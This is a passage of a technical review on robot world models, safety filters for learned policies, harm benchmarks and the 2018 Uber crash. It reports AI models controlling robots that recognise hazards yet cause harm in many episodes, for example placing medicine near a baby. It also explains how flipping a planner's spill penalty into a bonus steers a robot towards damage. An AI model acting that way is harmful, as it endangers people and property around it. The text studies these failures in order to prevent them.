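*Beyond the Happy Path* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with a baseline that predicts no motion by copying the first image. It used simulated grasps, about half of them involving failures such as a push or a slip, and measured the distance between the predicted and true positions of points on the object over the next 16 images. The average error was 9.38 pixels for the baseline and 8.40 for the best model, and two models did worse than the baseline. The models had not been trained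 on this simulator, which may explain part of the error. But Cosmos 3 Nano, a smaller version of Cosmos 3, predicted the gripper's position much better than the baseline (5.87 pixels against 9.47) and the object's position only slightly better (9.07 against 9.38).

They also tested predictions of how the outcomes of two actions differ, which a robot needs in order to choose between them. They ran 100 pairs of different actions from the same starting scene and measured the error in the predicted difference. The baseline, which predicts no difference, had an error of 6.06 on their scale. Cosmos 3 Nano had an error of 7.35, so on this measure a robot would have done better to assume that both actions had the same effect. *ActTrail* (2026) uses a similar test and reports smaller errors for a model that also predicts the paths of points in the image.

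### The bias towards predicted success

Models that predict video of a robot's actions often show a missed grasp as a success. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) call this error optimism bias in *MiraBench*. They altered actions from successful attempts so that they should fail, for example by weakening the grip or opening the gripper too early. A vision-language model then judged whether the predicted video still showed a success. The six models that take motor commands as input predicted the failure in only 12.8% to 48.7% of cases.

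Further training on successful demonstrations from a humanoid robot made the smaller version of DreamDojo worse at predicting failures. Its score fell from 48.7% to 23.1%, while the share of its predictions for good actions that showed the task completed rose from 14% to 92%. The larger version scored 12.8% for predicting failures both before and after the training. Yang and colleagues did not execute the altered actions, so some of them might have worked in reality.

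Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, removed that doubt by running the altered actions in a simulator. They tested Cosmos Policy, the world-action model with a planning mode, on 484 action sequences that had failed in LIBERO. The model gave 79% of them a value above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its average value was 0.601 for the failed sequences and 0.603 for successful ones, so the values hardly distinguished failure from success.

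The likely cause is that robot training data consists mostly of successful demonstrations. Yang and colleagues describe a model's prediction as the product of two factors: what usually happens in a scene like this, and the evidence from the action being considered. Suppose 99 out of 100 training videos of a mug end in a successful grasp, and the robot is considering an action 20 times as common in failed attempts as in successful ones. The odds of success drop from 99:1 to about 5:1, so the model still predicts success with a probability of 83%. That probability would be correct if the robot's actions came from the same source as the training data, but it's wrong when the model is used to check actions nobody demonstrated.

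A second cause is that the data rarely include two different actions in the same scene. Xu and colleagues prove that if each scene appears with only one action, a predictor that ignores the action can fit the data exactly as well as one that uses it, because the scene already determines the action. Trained models may still use the action, since they can learn from similar scenes, but the proof suggests why adding failed attempts may not be enough. The training data for Cosmos Policy already included some failed attempts, and showing them to the model more often left the 79% almost unchanged.

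The worst error for a model used as a check is to predict success for an action that will fail, because the robot then executes that action. When the model wrongly predicts failure, the robot loses time or picks another action. A planner's search increases the danger because it favours actions whose predicted results are too good.

### What an imperfect check achieves

Suppose a policy proposes 1,000 grasps, of which 100 would fail. A check passes 60 of those 100 and wrongly rejects 45 of the 900 good ones:

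| | Would fail | Would succeed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 60 | 855 | 915 |
| Rejected | 40 | 45 | 85 |

With the check, the robot executes 915 of the 1,000 grasps and 60 of them fail, a failure rate of 6.6% compared with 10% without the check. The check classifies 895 grasps correctly, while a check that approved every grasp would classify 900 correctly and prevent no failures. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to compare checks, and developers need to report separately how often a check approves grasps that fail and how often it rejects grasps that would succeed.

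Running the same check twice wouldn't help much, because it would probably pass the same 60 bad grasps again. If the robot replaces each rejected grasp with a new proposal from the same policy and checks the new grasp too, its failure rate stays at about 6.6%.

The error rates that Xu and colleagues measured for Cosmos Policy give a worse result. At a threshold of 0.5, the model passed 79% of the failing sequences and rejected 30.5% of the successful ones. At those rates, the check would let through 79 bad grasps and 626 good ones from the 1,000, for a failure rate of 11.2%, compared with 10% without the check.

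Rare accidents are even harder to prevent without false alarms. If one grasp in 1,000 would break something and the check had the error rates in the table, it would cut the accident rate from 0.1% to about 0.06% and reject about 125 harmless grasps for every accident it prevented. An operator who sees that many false alarms may well turn the check off.

### Videos that no action can reproduce

World-action models (WAMs) have a related problem, because many of them choose actions to match a predicted future. If the prediction is wrong, the action probably will be too. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (Guo, Yan et al., 2026) reports that existing WAMs often predict the wrong motion in unfamiliar settings. It attributes these errors to the use of video generators built to make attractive videos, and to the loss of general knowledge when developers add parts for producing actions.

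They tested video models on 50 pictures of robot scenes, each with an instruction, and had a language model judge whether the generated video followed the instruction. The generator they started from, Wan2.1, did so in 4% of cases, the largest Cosmos 3 model in 78%, and their own model in 90%. This test doesn't measure whether the predictions are correct, because no robot carried out the tasks for comparison, and a model that showed every task ending in success would score 100%. Their policy did better than Fast-WAM on a real robot after training on the same data, which is some evidence that better videos lead to better actions.

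A video can also look right and still be useless for control. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?*, trained an inverse dynamics model on 9,637 hours of robot data. They then had it recover actions from different videos of LIBERO tasks that it had not seen, and executed those actions in the simulator:

| Source of the actions | Success rate |
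|---|---|
| Recorded actions, replayed directly | 72.3% |
| Recovered from recorded video | 57.0% |
| Recovered from video by Cosmos | 0.4% |
| Recovered from video by Wan2.2 | 0.3% |

The inverse dynamics model stayed the same, so the drop from 57.0% to under 1% must come from the generated videos. Even with 50 tries per task, the chance of at least one success was only about 5%. The generators used much of their capacity on the background and drew grippers that looked flat or had impossible finger positions. A gripper that is a centimetre off can miss the mug, even though a person watching the video might not notice the error.

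The remedy was to train the video generators on the actions as well as the images. During training, the inverse dynamics model recovered an action from each generated image, and a penalty applied if that action differed from the real one. This raised the success rates to 51.7% for Cosmos and 47.0% for Wan2.2. These results may be inflated, because the same inverse dynamics model was used to train the generators and to score them. But the training also helped LingBot-VA, a WAM that produces its own actions, raising its success rate on LIBERO-Plus from 35.1% to 47.2%.

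### Ranking policies inside a world model

Developers also use world models to compare policies without running a robot. The policy runs on predicted images, as in HaWMPO, but its network stays fixed. To check the predictions, developers compare the policy's success rate over many such runs with its success rate on a real robot. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) measures the agreement by the correlation between the two rates across policies.

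Techstrong's *From Words to Worlds* (2026) says the video company Runway reported a correlation of 0.95 for eight robot policies. With only eight policies, the true correlation could be as low as about 0.74 at 95% confidence. *GigaWorld-1* describes a much larger study, with seven video world models and over 324,000 simulated rollouts paired with real executions. It notes that researchers still know little about what makes a world model reliable for this purpose.

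A world model whose predicted success rates correlate highly with real ones can still be a poor check, because a check has to judge each attempt and averages can hide errors about single attempts. Suppose three policies succeed in 30%, 50% and 70% of real attempts, and a world model predicts every success correctly but shows half of all failures as successes. Its predicted success rates would be 65%, 75% and 85%. These rank the policies correctly and have a correlation of 1 with the real rates, but a check that used this model would let through half of the failing actions.

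Developers can look for dangerous behaviour in the same way, without putting people or property at risk. Google DeepMind has used its video generator Veo to search for unsafe behaviour by its Gemini Robotics policies. Engineers can investigate any accidents the model predicts. The absence of predicted accidents is much less informative, because a model with optimism bias may show a clean grasp where the real robot would knock over the glass. A high correlation between predicted and real success rates doesn't show that the model predicts accidents reliably, since a policy can succeed at its task and still cause harm.

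### Training on failures

The obvious remedy for optimism bias is to train world models on failures. Xu and colleagues took successful demonstrations, changed the actions at one moment by varying amounts, ran the changed versions, and recorded the outcomes. They then trained Cosmos Policy further on the resulting 242 failures and 580 successes, along with its original data. Because each changed attempt matches the original up to the change, the data include different actions that lead to different outcomes from nearly the same situation.

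On the 484 failed sequences, the share with a value above 0.5 fell to 30%. Three more training runs gave less improvement, and the average of all four was 38%. The best run also rejected more good sequences than before, 38.0% compared with 30.5%. For the 1,000 grasps, its error rates would give a failure rate of 5.1%, about half the rate without a check, but the robot would have to reject 342 of the 900 good grasps.

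The type of failure also mattered. Xu and colleagues compared 140 of their constructed failures with 140 failures that occurred when the policy ran by itself. The average value of successful sequences was only 0.014 higher than that of failed ones with the policy's own failures, but 0.124 higher with the constructed failures. The policy's own failures had mainly lowered the values the model gave to all sequences, successful or not. But the two sets also differed in the kinds and timing of failures, so the matching starts may not fully explain the gap.

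The method also worked on a real robot arm. Xu and colleagues trained Ctrl-World on attempts to pick up and place a cup, then tested it on 30 action sequences that had failed. When the training data contained only successes, the model's prediction was closer to a success than to the real failure in 27 cases. With failures included, that number fell to 10. The sample is small, and the improvement did not clearly carry over from cups to cubes.

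Better predictions didn't reliably lead to better control. When Xu and colleagues used the retrained model to choose among several actions, they found no statistically clear benefit. Cosmos Policy uses one network to predict and to act, so the extra training can make its actions worse. In one test on RoboCasa, the number of times it opened a drawer in 30 attempts fell from 28 to 17, although longer training recovered most of the loss.

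*Beyond the Happy Path* found similar gains and limits with failures from a simulator. It produced a large set of failed grasps by shifting, rotating or mistiming successful ones. Training on this data, with extra weight on the objects and the points of contact, reduced Cosmos 3 Nano's error in object positions by 28%. Its error in predicting the difference between two actions fell from 7.35 to 4.17, bringing it below the error from assuming no difference. But some of this improvement probably came from adapting to the simulator. In a separate comparison, training on successful grasps alone reduced the object error from 9.07 pixels to 7.70, and replacing half of them with failures lowered it only to 7.06. For DreamDojo, the full training increased the object error from 9.57 pixels to 11.62.

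Failed attempts are easy to collect, and a world model can learn from data that would harm an imitating policy. *Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026) added 8,000 failed attempts at pushing a T-shaped block. A policy that imitated them dropped from 15.1% to 13.6%. A policy that practised inside a world model trained on them improved from 17.3% to 18.5% on average, though this is within the variation between runs. *WorldGuide* (2026) also collects failures from partly trained policies, because these failures often come close to succeeding and so help the model learn the boundary between success and failure.

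### Reporting uncertainty

A world model that can't predict an outcome could still output an estimate of its uncertainty, and the robot could then stop or ask for help. One measure of uncertainty is the disagreement between several predictors, which EmbodiedSkills uses when it compares candidate actions.

Disagreement among predictors is a weak test for optimism bias, because predictors that all learned from successful demonstrations may share the bias. The test should work better if the predictors have also trained on failures.

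Developers can test an uncertainty estimate with the same counts they use to test the check. In the example, the check passed 915 grasps, of which 60 failed. Suppose the robot also skips the 100 grasps about which the model is least certain. If these include 30 of the 60 failures, the failure rate falls from 6.6% to 3.7%, but the robot also skips 70 more good grasps. If the uncertainty estimate is no better than chance, the 100 grasps will include only about six or seven failures, and the failure rate will stay about the same.

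Evaluating the predicted outcome adds its own errors. Khose, Zhang and colleagues found that no single vision-language model could reliably tell from a generated video whether a robot had completed its task. Different models made opposite mistakes, and combining their outputs didn't cancel the mistakes out. A check that relies on such a model can therefore pass a bad action even when the world model correctly predicts the failure.

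A robot can also test its prediction while it moves. *Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models* (2026) describes FFDC, a method that, like VLA-Corrector, compares the predicted future with camera images and interrupts the action chunk if they differ too much. This can catch a missed grasp soon after the gripper closes, even if the world model predicted success.

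## Experiments on stopping unsafe actions

In 2025 and 2026, several teams measured the damage robots do while they work, which success rates leave out. They found that skilled VLAs often act unsafely and that more skill doesn't reliably make them safer. Other teams built filters that check each action before the robot executes it. In experiments, these filters prevented many accidents but not all, and robots with the most cautious filters left many tasks unfinished.

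### Successful but unsafe

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored the safety of ordinary runs on two simulated benchmarks, LIBERO and RoboCasa-365 (a set of kitchen tasks), without changing the tasks or the policies. A run counted as unsafe if, for example, the robot pressed on something with more than 200 newtons, moved an object unrelated to the task by more than 5 mm, or tilted an object it was carrying by more than 15°. The scoring left out rules that a task requires breaking, such as the tilt limit when the robot puts a bottle in a wine rack.

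Fifteen policies succeeded in more than 90% of their LIBERO runs, and each was unsafe in 18% to 28% of runs. In the kitchen, between 38% and 56% of each policy's successful runs broke at least one rule. Among five kitchen policies tested from the same starting conditions, success rates ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, but the share of safe runs stayed between 48.9% and 52.0%.

Learning to predict the future didn't make policies noticeably safer. On LIBERO, the world-action model Cosmos Policy was safe in 77.1% of runs and the VLA π0.5 in 77.6%. Fan and colleagues suggest this is partly because the training objective doesn't penalize contact force or a tilted load.

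Some of these violations are minor, such as a 5 mm nudge. Simulated contact forces may also be inaccurate. In one kitchen task, every successful run of every policy broke a rule, so the task or the rule may be at fault. But the problem also appeared in a small test on a real robot arm, where 4 of 26 successful attempts were unsafe.

On LIBERO, excessive force typically lasted a single control step, with little gradual build-up. A policy that reacts only after sensing the force can't prevent such an impact.

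### The same movement in a dangerous scene

A robot can also cause harm by doing what it was told. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs of tasks that need the same movement, one safe and one dangerous, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a cooktop. They trained four VLAs on the safe versions only. As the VLAs improved at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the dangerous ones.

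The pattern held on a real robot arm, where π0 completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones. When handing something to a baby, represented by a soft mannequin, it succeeded 89% of the time with harmless objects and 82% with a dangerous one.

In simulation, π0 completed 33% of the dangerous tasks but reached the point just before completion in 61%, so a failed attempt at a dangerous task isn't necessarily a refusal.

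The instructions in these tests named the dangerous combination. In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) also tested harmless-sounding instructions, such as "close the microwave" when a cat is in the door's path. Their benchmark has 91 hazardous household scenes in which the only safe response is not to carry out the task, and 12 similar scenes without a hazard.

π0.5 caused harm in 19.0% of the hazardous episodes. After further training on harmless demonstrations, its success in the safe scenes doubled from 19.4% to 38.9%, and its harm rate rose to 34.6%. It never declined a task by staying still, either before or after the training. Chang and colleagues caution that VLAs still fail most of these tasks, so a low harm rate mainly reflects a lack of skill.

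### Recognising a danger and acting anyway

Chang and colleagues also let twelve general-purpose models, which take in images and text, control the robot through commands such as "pick" and "place". In a separate test, they asked each model whether carrying out the instruction would be risky. GPT-6 Astra answered yes for 89.0% of the hazardous instructions, but when it controlled the robot, it refused in 56.8% of episodes and caused harm in 39.2%. Across all twelve models, the robot caused harm in 37.4% of episodes.

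In about half of the harmful episodes, the model never mentioned the victim or the hazard in the notes it wrote while acting. The models could often identify the danger when asked, but nothing in the control program made them consider it before acting. This resembles the earlier distinction between encoding a world model and using it.

Having the models write a short reasoning before each action didn't lower the harm rate, which was 41.0% with the reasoning and 39.5% without it. Telling them that the people and animals in the images were living beings, not dolls, lowered the rate from 37.4% to 30.4%. Engineers could instead require an answer to the risk question before every task and stop the robot if the answer is yes. It is unclear how well this would work, because Chang and colleagues asked the question only about hazardous scenes and so didn't measure false alarms.

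### Charging for danger or forbidding it

The simplest way to add safety to a planner is the guardrail cost that LeCun favours. The planner chooses the actions that minimise

goal cost + λ · Σ c(sₜ),

where the sum runs over the predicted states sₜ, c is zero in safe states and positive in dangerous ones, and λ sets how much danger matters.

A planner that subtracts a penalty for risk can still choose a risky action if the action makes enough progress. In the mug example, the score was progress minus 5 times the spill probability. The wide reach makes 0.7 more progress than the short one, so the planner would still choose it at a spill probability of 13%. A stricter planner discards every candidate whose predicted spill probability exceeds a fixed limit. The wide reach has a 2% risk, so the planner takes it if the limit is 5%, but a limit of 1% leaves only the short reach, and the robot never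 gets the mug.

### Keeping a way out

A planner that looks two seconds ahead can approve an action that makes an accident inevitable in the third second. A predictive safety filter avoids this by approving an action only if a safe continuation remains afterwards. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, define one version, which needs a backup policy such as braking:

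1. Predict the state that the proposed action leads to.
2. Predict what happens if the backup policy takes over from there.
3. Approve the action if the backup avoids every failure and ends in a state where it can remain safe, such as a standstill.
4. Otherwise, run the backup policy now.

If the robot starts in a state from which the backup works and the predictions are correct, it stays safe indefinitely, because each approved action leads to another state from which the backup works. When the filter rejects an action, the robot follows a backup sequence that the previous prediction showed to be safe.

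A control barrier condition achieves something similar without predicting a whole sequence. Engineers choose a function h(x) that is at least zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter then allows only commands u that satisfy

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x),

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes under the command and α is a positive constant. Far from danger h is large, so it may fall quickly. At the boundary h is zero, so it may not fall at all. If the condition always holds, h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−αt), which never becomes negative.

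Suppose h is the distance between the robot's hand and the glass, minus a margin of 5 cm. When the hand approaches at speed v, h falls at rate v, so the condition becomes v ≤ αh. With α = 2 per second, the hand may approach at 40 cm/s when it is 25 cm from the glass, at 10 cm/s when it is 10 cm away, and not at all at 5 cm. If the policy commands a higher speed, the filter substitutes the nearest permitted one. The filter needs very little computation, but it assumes that the hand can slow down instantly. For a heavy robot, h also has to account for braking.

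### A prediction made in advance

A robot that drives towards a person at speed v, reacts after a delay t and brakes at a rate b travels

vt + v²/(2b)

before it stops. With a delay of 0.2 s and braking of 2 m/s², a robot at 1.5 m/s needs 0.86 m and one at 2 m/s needs 1.4 m. If the person stands 1 m away, only the slower robot may continue.

An engineer can solve this formula for the highest safe speed at each distance and store the results. The limit is 1.07 m/s at 0.5 m, 1.64 m/s at 1 m and 2.46 m/s at 2 m. The robot then measures the distance and looks up the limit. This rule is reactive by the definition used here, because the robot predicts nothing while it runs, but it permits the same speeds as a check that calculates the stopping distance each time. Like the linear-quadratic regulator, it shows that a reactive robot can take account of consequences.

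The stored rule also fails when conditions change. If a wet floor halves the braking rate, a robot at 1.64 m/s needs 1.67 m to stop, so it would hit a person 1 m away. The rule also assumes the person stands still. A run-time calculation could use a new measurement of the floor or the person's speed without a new table.

### Harms that are hard to write down

Distance to a person is easy to measure, but there is no simple formula for whether a bag of sweets is about to spill. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, dealt with such cases by working in the compact features of a learned world model. A classifier ℓ, trained on labelled images, gives a negative number if a failure has already happened. The safety value V then measures whether a failure is still avoidable:

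V(s) = min{ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a))},

where f(s, a) is the state that the world model predicts after action a. The minimum means that one failure anywhere in the future makes the value negative. The maximum means that the robot will do its best to avoid it.

For a glass, ℓ might be 1 when it stands upright, 0.5 when it leans slightly, 0.2 when it leans past its balance point, and −1 when it has fallen. A slightly leaning glass returns upright if the robot lets go, so its safety value is 0.5. A glass past its balance point will fall whatever the robot does, so its safety value is −1 even though nothing has spilled yet.

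A neural network learns the safety value by reinforcement learning inside the world model, and a fallback policy is trained with it to keep that value high. On the robot, the filter predicts the state after each proposed action. If that state's safety value is above a small threshold, the robot executes the action. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over.

In one simulated run, a robot knocked over two blocks while reaching between them. The classifier detected the failure at step 28, once the blocks had fallen. The safety value had turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

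For the test on a real arm, Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model on 1,300 recordings of a robot handling an open bag of Skittles. Of these, 1,000 showed random movements, 150 careful lifts and 150 spills. They also trained a deliberately bad policy to lift the bag by its closed end, using demonstrations with a sealed bag to avoid a mess. This policy spilled Skittles from an open bag in 73.4% of 15 attempts. The filter reduced the rate to 26.4%, and three of the four remaining spills involved a single Skittle.

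The filter didn't hinder a good policy, which spilled one Skittle in 15 attempts with or without it. It also worked when the researchers changed the colour of the bag or the background. But it failed to prevent spills from bags of plain and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. Presumably the image features generalized to the new bags better than the predictions of how the bags would move.

*Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) applies the method to a Unitree G1 humanoid walking around obstacles. The filter runs on a graphics card outside the robot.

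### When the filter's own model is wrong

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows how a world model can mislead a safety filter. The training data never showed the simulated car entering one forbidden area. When the world model had to predict what would happen as the car drove in, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place.

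Their remedy, UNISafe, trains several predictors and treats strong disagreement between them as a failure that the robot must avoid, like a collision. They tested it on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in each outcome, out of 1,000 runs for each version. The last column gives the share of steps at which the filter replaced the policy's action.

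| Version | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| Filter without uncertainty | 68 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| UNISafe | 72 | 20 | 8 | 38 |
| UNISafe, broader uncertainty measure | 54 | 18 | 28 | 51 |

UNISafe halved the failures and raised the number of safe successes. The version in the last row, which also counts ordinary randomness as uncertainty, prevented slightly more failures but left so many tasks unfinished that the robot succeeded less often than without a filter. Nakamura and colleagues saw a similar effect in the two-block task when they made a competing filter's risk threshold stricter. Failures fell from 28% to 22%, but unfinished tasks rose from 4% to 70%.

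*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) tested a case in which all the predictors shared an error. A simulated car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Their predictions still agreed, and the filters that relied on existing warning signals did not prevent a crash.

Cao and Bansal's filter instead measures how far the last predictions were from what the robot then observed. It considers all states within a similar distance of the new prediction and uses the lowest safety value among them. As the car entered the slippery zone, the errors grew, the safety value dropped, and the filter steered away in time. This works when a few small prediction errors precede the accident. It would help less with a glass that tips at the first touch, although the filter is most cautious at the start, before it has any observations.

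### How many safe actions a filter must refuse

Mootz and colleagues show that even a well-calibrated filter will raise some false alarms if its features don't distinguish safe situations from dangerous ones. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 recorded actions are hazardous, and the camera can't tell a full glass from an empty one. If 300 of the 900 safe actions look the same to the filter as a hazardous one, it must refuse at least a third of the safe actions to stop every hazard. Mootz and colleagues call this share the overlap.

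A world model's features may have a large overlap because the model learned to predict images, and a detail that matters for safety may contribute little to that prediction. Mootz and colleagues compared three remedies in a simulated navigation task. One adds a safety classifier to the trained world model, another includes safety labels in the world model's training, and the third trains a separate image encoder on the safety labels alone. The separate encoder had the lowest overlap, blocked the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals.

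Developers can also limit the share of hazardous actions that the filter lets through. They collect hazardous actions that the filter didn't train on and rank them by the filter's danger score. With 99 such actions and a target of 5%, they set the threshold at the fifth-lowest score. A new hazardous action then has at most a 5% chance of passing, if it comes from the same kind of situations as the 99.

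This guarantee applies to each hazardous action, not to each day or each robot. If a policy proposes 20 independent hazardous actions, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 64%.

### Training the policy instead

The alternative to a filter is to make the policy itself safer. SafeVLA, a method from 2025, does this with reinforcement learning that limits the average cost of safety violations. Methods of this type maximise

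reward − λ(cost − limit),

and raise λ whenever the average cost exceeds the limit. Because the limit applies to an average, a policy that causes one collision with a cost of 10 in every 100 runs satisfies a limit of 0.1, just like a policy that causes a trivial bump with a cost of 0.1 in every run.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) criticises such soft penalties and instead uses reachability during training. The policy pursues its task where the learned safety value is high and practises recovery where it is low. Over five benchmarks, this reduced the cumulative safety cost by 57% on average and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points compared with SafeVLA. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a VLA on safety costs that a video world model predicts. Like HaWMPO, it avoids the physical damage that unsafe trial and error causes on a real robot, a problem that *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) points out.

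Safety training can also use recorded runs. Fan and colleagues paired successful runs by π0.5, one safe and one unsafe from the same starting point, and used 607 of these pairs to train the policy to prefer the safe run. The share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%.

Teaching the policy to refuse dangerous instructions produced the largest improvement, far greater than that of any filter described above. Chen and colleagues mixed the safe demonstrations with an equal number of computer-generated ones in which the robot receives a dangerous instruction, approaches the objects and then withdraws. After this training, π0 completed 0.4% of the dangerous tasks on the real arm, down from 39.6%, and its success rate on safe tasks stayed about the same.

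However, the refusal demonstrations came from the same set of scenarios as the tests. In simulation, the remaining failures were concentrated in pairs whose safe and dangerous versions look or sound alike, which suggests that the policy had learned to recognise certain objects and words more than to foresee harm. Safety training may also fail to carry over to other hazards. When Chang and colleagues tested a version of π0.5 that had been safety-trained on a different benchmark, it caused harm in 20.9% of their hazardous episodes, slightly more than the ordinary version.

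*VLSA* (2025) argues for an explicit constraint layer at run time because a trained policy still depends on its own probabilistic outputs. This is a good reason to add a filter, but a filter with a learned world model also depends on its training data, as the M&M's showed. The two methods can be combined, and a safer policy would trigger the filter less often.

### Detectors without a world model

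A robot can also detect problems without predicting what its actions will do. Some detectors compare the current camera image with the training data and raise an alarm if the image looks unfamiliar. Seo and colleagues object that such an alarm doesn't give the robot a way to respond. Stopping is often reasonable for an arm above a table, but it won't keep a bag that is already tipping from falling over.

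Chen and colleagues used a vision-language model to judge danger from the meaning of the camera image and the instruction. The model checked both at the start of the task and about every 20 steps, and could make the robot hold still. Averaged over seven kinds of hazard, it caught 77% of the dangerous tasks and wrongly stopped 10% of the safe ones. It caught every electrical hazard but missed every threat to property, such as throwing away valuables. If one instruction in 100 were dangerous, a detector with these error rates would raise about 13 false alarms for each danger it caught.

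This detector covers harms that a filter trained on spills can't, but it classifies the task rather than the movement, so it would treat the straight reach and the wide reach for the mug the same way.

### What a filter has to be given

People have to define what counts as harm for each filter. Nakamura and colleagues labelled the images of spilled sweets by hand, so their filter prevents spills but does not stop the gripper from injuring a person's fingers. A new kind of harm normally requires new labels and a new safety value. *AnySafe* (2025) makes this easier by letting the user provide an image at run time of the outcome the robot should avoid.

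An image can't show every harm, though. A closed medicine bottle next to a baby looks harmless, and the injury may come an hour after the robot has left. In Chang and colleagues' tests, the general-purpose models caused harm in 61.1% of such poisoning episodes, compared with 8.6% of electrical ones. Claude Fable 5.2 placed medicine next to a baby while planning to stay "clear of the baby", so it was trying to avoid a collision, not a poisoning.

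A definition of harm can also be too strict. The policy that succeeded most often at switching on a microwave still broke one of Fan and colleagues' rules in 57.1% of its successful runs. A filter that enforced those rules might stop the robot from using the microwave.

A filter also needs to observe whatever the danger depends on. Mootz and colleagues prove that a better encoder can recover details that the world model discarded, but not details missing from the observation. If a person stands behind the robot and no sensor covers that area, the stopping-distance rule will permit full speed. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a benchmark with 66 base scenarios, therefore includes blocked views, changed camera angles and unusual lighting in its safety tests.

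Finally, a filter needs a safe alternative to the action it rejects. The proof for the predictive filter assumes that the backup policy works, but a learned one may not. With the plain M&M's, the filter intervened before the spill, but the sweets still fell out. Refusing at the outset is usually safest, and 88% of the safe refusals in Chang and colleagues' tests came before the arm moved. Once a robot is holding a pan of hot oil or halfway through a step, it may have no safe way to stop.

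### Better prediction for a harmful goal

A world model is as useful for causing harm as for preventing it. Suppose somebody who wants to ruin the papers on the table turns the spill penalty in the mug robot's score into an equal bonus. The straight reach now scores 2.4, the wide one 0.9 and the short one 0.1, so the robot takes the reach that is most likely to spill. The robot needs no new training to do this, whereas a policy that only imitates would need demonstrations of spilling or a suitable instruction that it had learned to follow. With a more accurate world model, the planner more reliably finds harmful actions that nobody demonstrated.

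The closest experimental evidence comes from VLAs, which became better at dangerous tasks as they became better at safe ones. Better prediction would probably have the same effect on a planner. LeCun's guardrails are therefore reliable only if the people who can change them are trustworthy.

One answer is to keep the filter separate from the goal, so that the person giving the instruction can't change the filter's definition of harm. Better predictions then improve both the filter and the planner. A separate spill filter would block the attempt to ruin the papers, but it would still let the robot put medicine within a child's reach.

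## Accident investigations of deployed systems

After a serious accident, investigators can often reconstruct what an automated vehicle detected, predicted and did, sometimes to a hundredth of a second. They have done this in detail for an Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in 2018 and a Cruise robotaxi that dragged one in 2023. Both vehicles predicted how other road users would move and planned around those predictions, so their accidents show how a check on consequences can fail on the road.

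An investigation can establish the causes of one accident, but not how often one design fails compared with another, which requires accident counts and miles driven for both. According to Cruise (2024), a filing that contains a law firm's report and a technical analysis, the 2023 accident was the fleet's first pedestrian injury in over five million miles. With only one event, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one injury in 900,000 miles to one in 200 million. Investigators also don't see the accidents that a check prevents, so if a planner avoids 99 of 100 potential collisions, they examine only the one that happened.

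### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, was travelling at about 44 mph under software control, with an operator in the driver's seat. This account follows the investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

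Uber's software detected objects with lidar (laser ranging), radar and cameras, and classified each as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to objects classed as "other", so it treated them as stationary. If a predicted path crossed the SUV's planned path, the software changed the plan.

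This was a consequence check, but it had two weaknesses. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. It also never assigned pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's observed speed, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. In Tempe it never did so once:

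| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
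| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

At an ordinary walking speed of 1.4 m/s, the woman would have covered nearly 8 metres in those 5.6 seconds. A few of her recorded positions would have been enough to project her path into the SUV's lane. But each time the software reclassified her, it started again from a single position, which doesn't show direction. When a classification lasted long enough to provide a second position, the software still predicted that she would follow the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do.

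The prediction at 1.5 seconds was especially harmful. The software treated the woman as a stationary object and planned to pass to the right of her, but she was walking from left to right. The plan therefore led towards where she was about to be, and the check accepted it because the prediction was wrong.

Uber could have anticipated a person crossing outside a crosswalk. Its vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people doing this, and the operators' training covered such encounters.

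### The second without braking

The software detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, and Uber's rules then kept it from braking hard. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. If avoiding a collision required more than this, the software suppressed braking for one second so that it could verify the hazard and work out another path, or the operator could take over. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres.

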